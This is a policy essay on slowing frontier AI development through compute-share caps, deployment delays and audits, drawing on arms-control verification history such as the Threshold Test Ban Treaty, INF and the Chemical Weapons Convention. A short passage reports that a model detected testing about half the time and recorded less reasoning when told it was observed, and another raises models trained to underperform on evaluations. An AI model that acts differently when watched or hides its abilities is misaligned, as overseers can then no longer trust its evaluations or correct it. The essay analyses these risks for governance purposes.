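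One limit is a delay, measured in days or months, before a company uses a new model in its own research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in November 2026 and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests nine months from the end of training. At g = 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 7 per cent during a 14-day wait and by almost three quarters during a nine-month wait.

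An auditor can't verify a delay from dates alone, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The auditor also has to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs run the restricted model, that the company isn't using a competitor's newest model instead, and that no chips are missing from the records. A limit set in days therefore needs much the same audit as a limit on compute.

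The last type limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities research. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then fund progress that its competitors could copy. The group would start the safety share at about 5 per cent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

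### Auditing shares of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could prove what share of its compute goes to each use. The company would first log every job on its chips and the number of GPU-hours it used (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log would name the owner, the code, the data and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the result. The company would also keep a transcript of the request unless the customer's contract forbids storing data.

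Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Spare, broken and newly installed chips would count as idle.

Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't move compute to safety research or customers without breaching the limit. If Westover and Sheffield's definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop its exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

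The company would then publish its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would state the likely error, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and give the conversion rates between types of chip. These rates matter because a company could lower its reported research share by undervaluing the chips its researchers use.

The report would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were really used for capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9^30). If a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45 per cent for a single report, and the cumulative chance would grow with each further report. Detecting a mislabelled project in the sample would still depend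 on someone recognising it from its description.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the limit with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. Both percentages include the compute used to serve customers when the company later trains on data from that use.

| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2 | 1 |
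| Other customer use | 19 | 51 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company would get some revenue in return. Customers probably have enough demand to use it. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Google's researchers already compete with paying customers for chips, and that Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of contracted work outstanding.

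In the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and have little confidence in any single detail of the plan. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

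A limit set as a percentage of a company's compute doesn't go out of date when chips improve, as a limit in FLOP does, but the amount of compute it allows grows with the company's total. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales of AI computing power do, 20 per cent of it after about 16 months would equal 66 per cent of the original total. To hold research compute constant, the regulator would have to lower the percentage every year.

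### Loopholes and the 6 per cent error

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They identify seven points of attack, most of them in the logging. Executives could lie, or employees could hide a project from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about two attacks that don't require an outright lie: moving research to compute outside the company, and classifying capabilities research as something else.

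The use of outside compute is hard to detect because it can look like ordinary business. Another firm could use the company's model to generate training data and sell the data back, and it would appear in the log only as a customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen would have each company declare that it does no such research, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries real liability.

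Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat, though this is a forecast and not a trial result. If this means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a reported 20 per cent could be as much as 26 per cent, which is still far below 66 per cent. But under the AI Futures Project's stricter limit, which allows 5 per cent for capabilities research, a company could use more than double its allowance and still be within the margin of error. As with hidden data centres, how low a useful limit can be depends on how precise the inspections are.

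The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. These are separate tasks, and Lifland notes that auditors must check both that the chips they can see do what the company claims and that there are no others. Only the first of these checks depends mainly on good logs.

It is also unclear whether safety research should get its compute from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model in which a regulator can take compute for safety research from capabilities research or from customers. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety work more time, but it also prolongs the dangerous period and makes customers wait longer for better models. If full-speed development has a 75 per cent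 chance of ending in catastrophe in the model, doing extra safety research early on with compute taken from customers lowers the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

If that is right, a minimum share for safety would achieve most of what a cap on research could. But the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured well. Dean and Larsen also want the delay to give governments time to write laws, which a minimum share for safety alone wouldn't do.

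### Thresholds for automated research

The shares above would apply whether or not anyone had found signs of danger, but the Institute for Progress proposes a conditional limit. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for how far each may go. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research on safety and on society's defences.

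The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write the guidelines with public input from AI companies, chip makers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would cover the risk thresholds, what human oversight automated research needs, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. The institute doesn't want companies to commit to particular guidelines yet, and it doesn't think the present level of automation justifies a shift. A breach would lead the government to consider a shift but wouldn't automatically trigger one.

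Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't sure the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. A threshold suits that uncertainty because people who expect research to be automated slowly can accept a limit they think no company will reach, while people who expect it to happen quickly get a limit that applies in time.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. The institute reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Unless the two sides agree on a number beforehand, they can dispute whether a doubling is the warning sign or ordinary progress.

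The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by several outside assessors. Three companies at that ceiling would together reach a 40 per cent risk in about 17 months, and the group concedes that this is enormously high by aviation standards. It prefers a risk limit because a limit set at a constant share gains most of its extra time early, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable. But companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it dislikes. A share limit applies equally to every company and leaves less room for that.

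### Limits that companies set and changed

So far companies have mostly set such limits for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had added a similar condition in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

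In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities.

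The tests gave weak support for that decision. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. The restriction on hacking addressed misuse by customers, the risk OpenAI had measured, but it couldn't show whether the model itself would behave well.

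Anthropic's later limits were stricter. Besides the 14-day wait, it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its security was still unsatisfactory by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The wait Anthropic chose for itself was less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommended that the law require.

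### Who should revise the limit

These cases support the objection that a company can loosen a limit it set for itself when the limit hurts its business. A company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Conditions that refer to competitors make this worse, because once one company relaxes its rules, the others are allowed to do the same.

Developers can reply that they see the evidence first. OpenAI learned of Astra's hacking abilities before the public could use the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, a figure that outsiders could hardly have collected. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by how well its base models predict text, and those measurements also come from the developer. An outside body that relied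 on published information would often tighten a limit too late.

But this argument supports letting developers tighten a limit and making them report what they find, not letting them loosen a limit on their own. The failed forecast behind the American supercomputer limit of 2002 is a warning against that. A law could let a company tighten its limit at once but require outside approval to relax it. Companies might then hesitate to tighten a limit for fear that they won't get approval to relax it later, so the law could let an emergency restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless the regulator extended it.

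To make that decision, the outside body would need evidence that wasn't selected by the company. Audited compute shares would supply part of it. The AI Futures Project also wants regulators to test unreleased models on a common capability scale, including private tests that developers can't train for. A company might train a model to underperform, so auditors would search its research records for signs of this and retrain the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability.

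Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators access like that of employees, but according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators aren't getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The regulator would also need its own experts. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, and says that managing a coordinated response to automated research would probably cost much more.

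Someone must also have the legal power to decide. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's legislative proposals include government authority to block unsafe models. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar instead want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator, according to the company's head of federal affairs in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would be a slow way to revise a percentage limit that applies to all of them.

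In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes to review the coverage criteria for developers at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Yearly reviews may be enough for deciding which companies a law covers, but they are too slow for a limit on automated research if that research is speeding up. Reports every two weeks would let a regulator review the limit every quarter. The existing limit should stay in force until the regulator decides, so that a company gains nothing by delaying the evidence.

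## Raising a suspected breach: consultation, clarification and inspection

Audits, electricity records and satellite images can show that something doesn't fit a party's declarations, but they rarely show why. A single alarm also proves little. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 parties cheat in a given year, and that a monitoring system raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the cheats and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of the honest parties. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alarms would mean cheating.

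A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish an innocent party more than five times out of six. Asking for an explanation first has few drawbacks and may bring in new evidence. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also pointed to cheating, the probability would rise from 15 to 77 per cent, and a third would raise it to 98 per cent. Checks are independent only if they fail for different reasons. A cryptocurrency mine can look like a hidden data centre both in a utility's records and in a satellite image, so the second check would add little to the first.

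The result also depends on how common cheating is. If 10 per cent of parties cheat, a party that sets off a single alarm has a 67 per cent chance of being a cheater. Two governments can therefore accept the same measurement and draw opposite conclusions if one trusts the suspect less.

### The usual sequence

Arms control treaties mostly deal with suspicions in a similar order, although few include every step.

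| Step | What it should produce before the next step |
|---|---|
| Private query | A specific question that names the site, the dates and the rule |
| Answer by a deadline | Facts, and an explanation of how they resolve the doubt |
| Technical commission | Measurements both sides accept, and a list of what they still dispute |
| Inspection | First-hand evidence from the site, and a record of any refusal of access |
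| Formal finding | A decision by an authorised body on whether a breach occurred |

The first query is private because states find it hard to withdraw a public accusation or admit a mistake they have publicly denied. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, reprinted by the National Academies, set up a joint commission where the United States and the Soviet Union could exchange questions and answers. A deadline keeps the suspected state from using such talks to gain time.

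The formal finding is separate because experts can measure what happened, but deciding whether it broke the treaty is a legal and political matter. Some investigators have an even narrower task. In Syria, the Fact-Finding Mission of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectors' organisation, had no mandate to say who was responsible for an attack (International Peace Institute, 2017). The parties gave the OPCW that power only in 2018.

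### A disputed measurement: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, because it limited a quantity that each side could only estimate in the other's tests. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give a detailed history. They favoured a complete test ban and are hard on the American officials who opposed one. According to their account, the number had little to do with verification. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits. The two sides also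 agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended excesses a year, in what officials called the "whoops" clause.

An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake. Stations measure their strength, or magnitude, and analysts work out the size of the explosion from

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

A and B come from earlier explosions of known size, and the bias correction allows for differences in the rock. The American values came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly, so the same explosion looks larger there. American scientists already knew how large such errors could be from a 1965 explosion in Alaska, which the Nevada formula estimated at 300 kilotons when it was actually 80.

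When the two countries began to observe the limit in 1976, the US Air Force reported several Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit more likely to look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

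Those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating objected to the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons appear legal. The geological difference was real, although it's reasonable to be suspicious of a correction that happens to clear a rival. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed this difference for incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress that van der Vink directed, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit.

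Some readings above the limit are unavoidable, because half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly more. Seismic estimates were supposedly accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials also misrepresented this uncertainty when they told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, as if a cheat could use the whole range. A cheat can't choose the error, and a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less.

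Repeated cheating is even riskier. With the same random error, a single 200-kiloton test would measure 150 kilotons or less about one time in five, but five such tests would all do so less than once in 2,000 times. This protection is weaker for AI, because a state may need only one large training run.

Combining several methods can reduce random error. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of

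K^(1/√n)

For K = 2, using two methods lowers the factor to about 1.6, and using three lowers it to about 1.5. Adding methods does not remove a bias that they all share. To remove it, the two sides needed to measure explosions of known size at each test site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, which could have settled doubts about the measurements, but only after ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent partly because senators had those doubts, and this blocked the exchange. The parties to a compute treaty could avoid this problem by calibrating their measurements before they ratify.

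President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes it, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could be about as accurate once both sides had calibrated them.

In 1988 the two countries tested the methods at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. CORRTEX measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department declared the test legal, although it had interpreted similar Soviet readings less generously. It was probably right about the American test, since a reading of 163 with an error factor of 1.3 is consistent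 with a yield as low as 125.

The experiment made ratification possible, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). In 1990 the parties agreed on a new protocol that provided for closer monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons, including on-site measurements. Ratification followed on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

### Commissions that could only talk

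The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met in private at least twice a year, resolved some early complaints. In 1975, for example, the United States asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet Union could stop without admitting anything or giving up much.

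The commission failed to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, despite years of talks. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because radars inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The two sides disagreed about the radar's purpose, but not about its existence or location.

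Soviet policy then changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 the government let a group of American congressmen visit the site and halted construction. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The six-year dispute did little damage because the radar was still unfinished. A large training run, by contrast, can finish in weeks or months, before a commission has met twice.

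Consultation can fail when neither side changes its mind, as it did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States privately raised a suspected Russian violation in 2013 and made it public in 2014. The treaty's commission discussed it in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve it. Inspectors could not investigate because regular inspections had ended on schedule in 2001.

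For years the United States didn't publicly name the missile, presumably to protect its sources, and Russia maintained that it didn't know which one the Americans meant. After Washington identified it as the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch equipment and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials didn't attend, because seeing the missile on the ground wouldn't establish how far it could fly. Russia also had complaints, chiefly about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

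A visit to a data centre would have the same limitation as the Russian display. Inspectors could see that 10,000 chips exist but not what the chips computed last month, so they would also need records from before the visit.

### Inspections that go ahead unless others stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has the most complete procedure of these treaties. A state that receives a query has to answer within ten days and explain how its answer resolves the doubt. If the questioner goes through the OPCW's Executive Council, the Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the state again has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the questioner can ask for further clarification, and the Council can have a group of experts write a factual report. After 60 days without a resolution, the questioner can request a special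 session of all the parties.

A party that doesn't want to wait can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory. The suspect gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

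The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which isn't yet in force, has the opposite rule. It requires 30 of the 51 council members to approve an inspection, so a suspect can avoid one if 22 members abstain or vote against it. The chemical rule makes inspections much easier to obtain. To discourage harassment, the Council reviews each inspection afterwards and considers whether an accuser who abused the procedure should pay its costs.

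By 2025, no party had ever requested a challenge inspection, although inspectors had been preparing for one since the convention came into force in 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that they still had to report regularly on their readiness. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence, provoking retaliatory requests, or seeming to clear the suspect if an inspection found nothing. The threat of inspections may also have deterred some cheating. We can't tell from the lack of requests how much each of these factors mattered, and nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a state determined to obstruct it.

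A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be too slow for some training runs. The convention's Verification Annex lets the inspected state keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive. That is enough time to hide or destroy some documents, but seldom a chemical plant. A developer with ten thousand H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, then delete the logs and switch the chips to ordinary work.

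### A refused inspection: North Korea, 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times over a period of years. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. That waste might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had really made.

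After talks failed, the agency requested a special inspection of the two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The agency's governing board gave it a month to comply. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

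The agency made a formal finding less than eight weeks after its request. North Korea's refusal of the inspection was itself a breach, so the agency didn't have to prove that the country had hidden plutonium. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that states could presume the refusal conceals a more serious one.

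The procedure had no way to enforce its finding. The Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let the inspectors in. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactors but put off the inspection for years. The inspectors never reached the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

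### Reasonable questions about compute

Suspicions about compute could start with several kinds of evidence, each with possible innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Possible innocent explanation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained electricity use | A factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a busy AI service | A list of equipment, a visit and the chips' logs |
| More chips bought than declared | Resale, spares or chips not yet installed | Serial numbers, delivery records and a count |
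| A whistleblower's report | A misunderstanding or a grudge | Interviews and logs for the period in question |
| A run that seems undercounted | A different counting rule or an arithmetic error | Separate estimates from hardware and architecture, and a partial repeat of the run |

Precise details in a query based on a whistleblower's report can identify the whistleblower. To reduce this risk, the accuser could ask for the logs of several sites over several months instead of one job on one day. But a vaguer question is easier for a state to evade, as the INF dispute showed. An international inspectorate could reduce the problem by hearing the whistleblower confidentially and asking the question in its own name.

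Electricity use is a good reason to ask for clarification, but it is weak evidence of a breach. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to tell from power readings alone what kind of work a chip is doing, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors. The paper describes a more useful way to respond to such a request, called "compute accounting", in which the operator uses audited logs to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

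Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or a tenth of the total. If inspectors can confirm how the site used 95 per cent of its chip-hours, the other 5 per cent allow at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap. That would rule out a run at the cap within a single month. Over two months, the unexplained hours add up to a full run, so the logs have to be more accurate for longer periods. The calculation also assumes that the operator has no unrecorded chips.

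Inspectors could check some log entries by repeating part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to estimate a site's total computing and compare it with the sum of the declared jobs. The meters only need to show whether there is a large gap, not identify each job.

If a training run seems undercounted, the parties can apply the lesson of the test ban almost directly. Using two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would lower the reading needed to prove a breach of a 10^24 FLOP limit from 2 × 10^24 to about 1.6 × 10^24. But if both methods rely on figures from the developer, their errors are hardly independent. The parties may also disagree about what to count, such as whether to include synthetic data, which would bias every comparison. They could detect this bias by training a small model together, using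 a known number of operations, and measuring the run with every method the treaty allows.

An operator with 10,000 H100s can perform over 3 × 10^24 FLOP before a ten-day deadline passes. If a query concerns a run that may still be under way, the operator should therefore have to keep its logs and, if the evidence is strong, pause the run. OPCW staff similarly asked the Syrian authorities not to move undeclared items at a military base, some of which might have been chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). The staff could not visit until January 2026 because conditions in 2025 were too dangerous. Pausing a run would be more disruptive to a developer than leaving items in place, so the treaty should let the pause expire unless inspectors confirm the suspicion within a few days.

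### Secrecy and the demand for more certainty

Any of these answers can reveal more than whether a party has complied. Logs can show how a company trains its models, and chip counts can show how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power for war. The same machines may also serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make such conflicts worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves some doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand more certainty, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up the cycle because software that is better at finding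 prohibited runs is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. A state may also worry about what a rival's future systems will infer from data it hands over today.

His historical example is the dispute over a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. No scientist could have derived either number, because each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

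The Threshold Test Ban Treaty supports part of this argument, because officials did treat uncertainty as evidence of cheating. It also counts against the more pessimistic part, since on-site measurements that looked intrusive in the 1970s helped end the dispute in 1990. Relations between the two countries had improved a great deal by then, so better measurement doesn't fully explain why the dispute ended.

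Researchers on AI verification mostly argue that inspectors can learn whether a party complied without learning much else. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and military secrets on the same chips. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Special-purpose devices would record what the chips do. A data centre that both sides had checked would analyse the records and release only the result, such as whether any run had exceeded the cap.

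*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link only fast enough for the text of questions and answers. This would make it very inefficient to join many groups for a large training run, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The paper also says that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Such inspections make an early agreement possible, but they require the kind of access that Daley expects states to resist.

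Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, to reduce dependence on any one. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work where employees are loyal or afraid. The monitoring devices still need years of development and testing, so the technical replies to Daley are mostly designs for now.

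Daley accepts the aim of these designs but wants the inspected party to be able to check what the devices collected, kept and passed on. Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if inspectors ask often enough, because the sequence of answers reveals the timing of a laboratory's experiments. He cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but notes that it doesn't show the approach would work against a hostile state.

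The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit. This is convincing for rules about how a state uses AI, because a chip looks the same whether it's working on a vaccine or a cyberattack. It is less convincing for a cap on training compute, which applies to a run whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to measure the run, but they wouldn't have to settle what it was for, the kind of question that blocked the talks over Krasnoyarsk.

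The parties would also have to decide how much certainty is enough, preferably before the first suspicion arises. They could specify the smallest undeclared run that monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley suggests that experts trusted by both sides test possible ways of cheating against these standards and publish the range of uncertainty, but not instructions for cheating. An international group of seismologists did comparable work for two decades before states used its methods in the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly to wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of tests that governments and laboratories could begin before there is a treaty.

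## Responding in steps when a state is in breach

Once inspectors have established that a state broke a limit, the other parties must decide how to respond. General treaty law allows them to suspend or end the treaty after a serious breach, but that makes little sense for a shared danger, because nobody is safer if every state exceeds the limit in reply. Several agreements therefore provide for a graduated response, a sequence of measures that begins with questions or help and grows more severe if the breach continues. The agreements on ozone, wildlife trade, greenhouse gases and Iran's nuclear programme have all used such a sequence, with very different results.

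### Help first: the Montreal Protocol

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) gives three ways to open a case under the Montreal Protocol. Another party can complain in writing, the treaty's secretariat can notice a problem in the data that states report, or a state can report itself. A state that receives a complaint normally has three months to answer. Within six months the file goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten states that usually meets twice a year. The accused state may join the discussion but may not help write or adopt the recommendations. The committee may gather information on that state's territory only with its consent. All the parties then decide at their next meeting.

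The parties to the Montreal Protocol choose from a short list of measures, reproduced in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. Item A is help, such as money, technology and training. Item B is a caution. Item C suspends specific rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in controlled substances or to receive funding.

In its first years, the committee mostly tried to get missing data from states. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that in 1993 it asked nine states to explain in person why they had persistently failed to report. Six came, and five brought their data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Mauritania responded almost at once when it was about to lose money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs under the protocol. Victor concludes that the committee's gentle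 methods work better with a "hard" edge behind them.

Russia was a more difficult case. Like other industrialised states, it had to stop consuming CFCs by January 1996. Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia had met the earlier limits only because its industry was collapsing. In 1995 it warned that it would miss the deadline and asked for up to five more years. The committee treated the warning as a self-report.

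The parties refused to formally extend the deadline. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, they recommended international aid for Russia but made payment conditional on Russia settling any open questions with the committee. They also allowed it to export the controlled substances to certain former Soviet states, which implied that it shouldn't export them elsewhere. Russia objected that the parties had gone straight to the harshest on a list of measures that ran from mild to severe, and it demanded a vote. The meeting instead recorded the decision as a consensus with one dissenter, a practice Werksman calls "consensus minus one".

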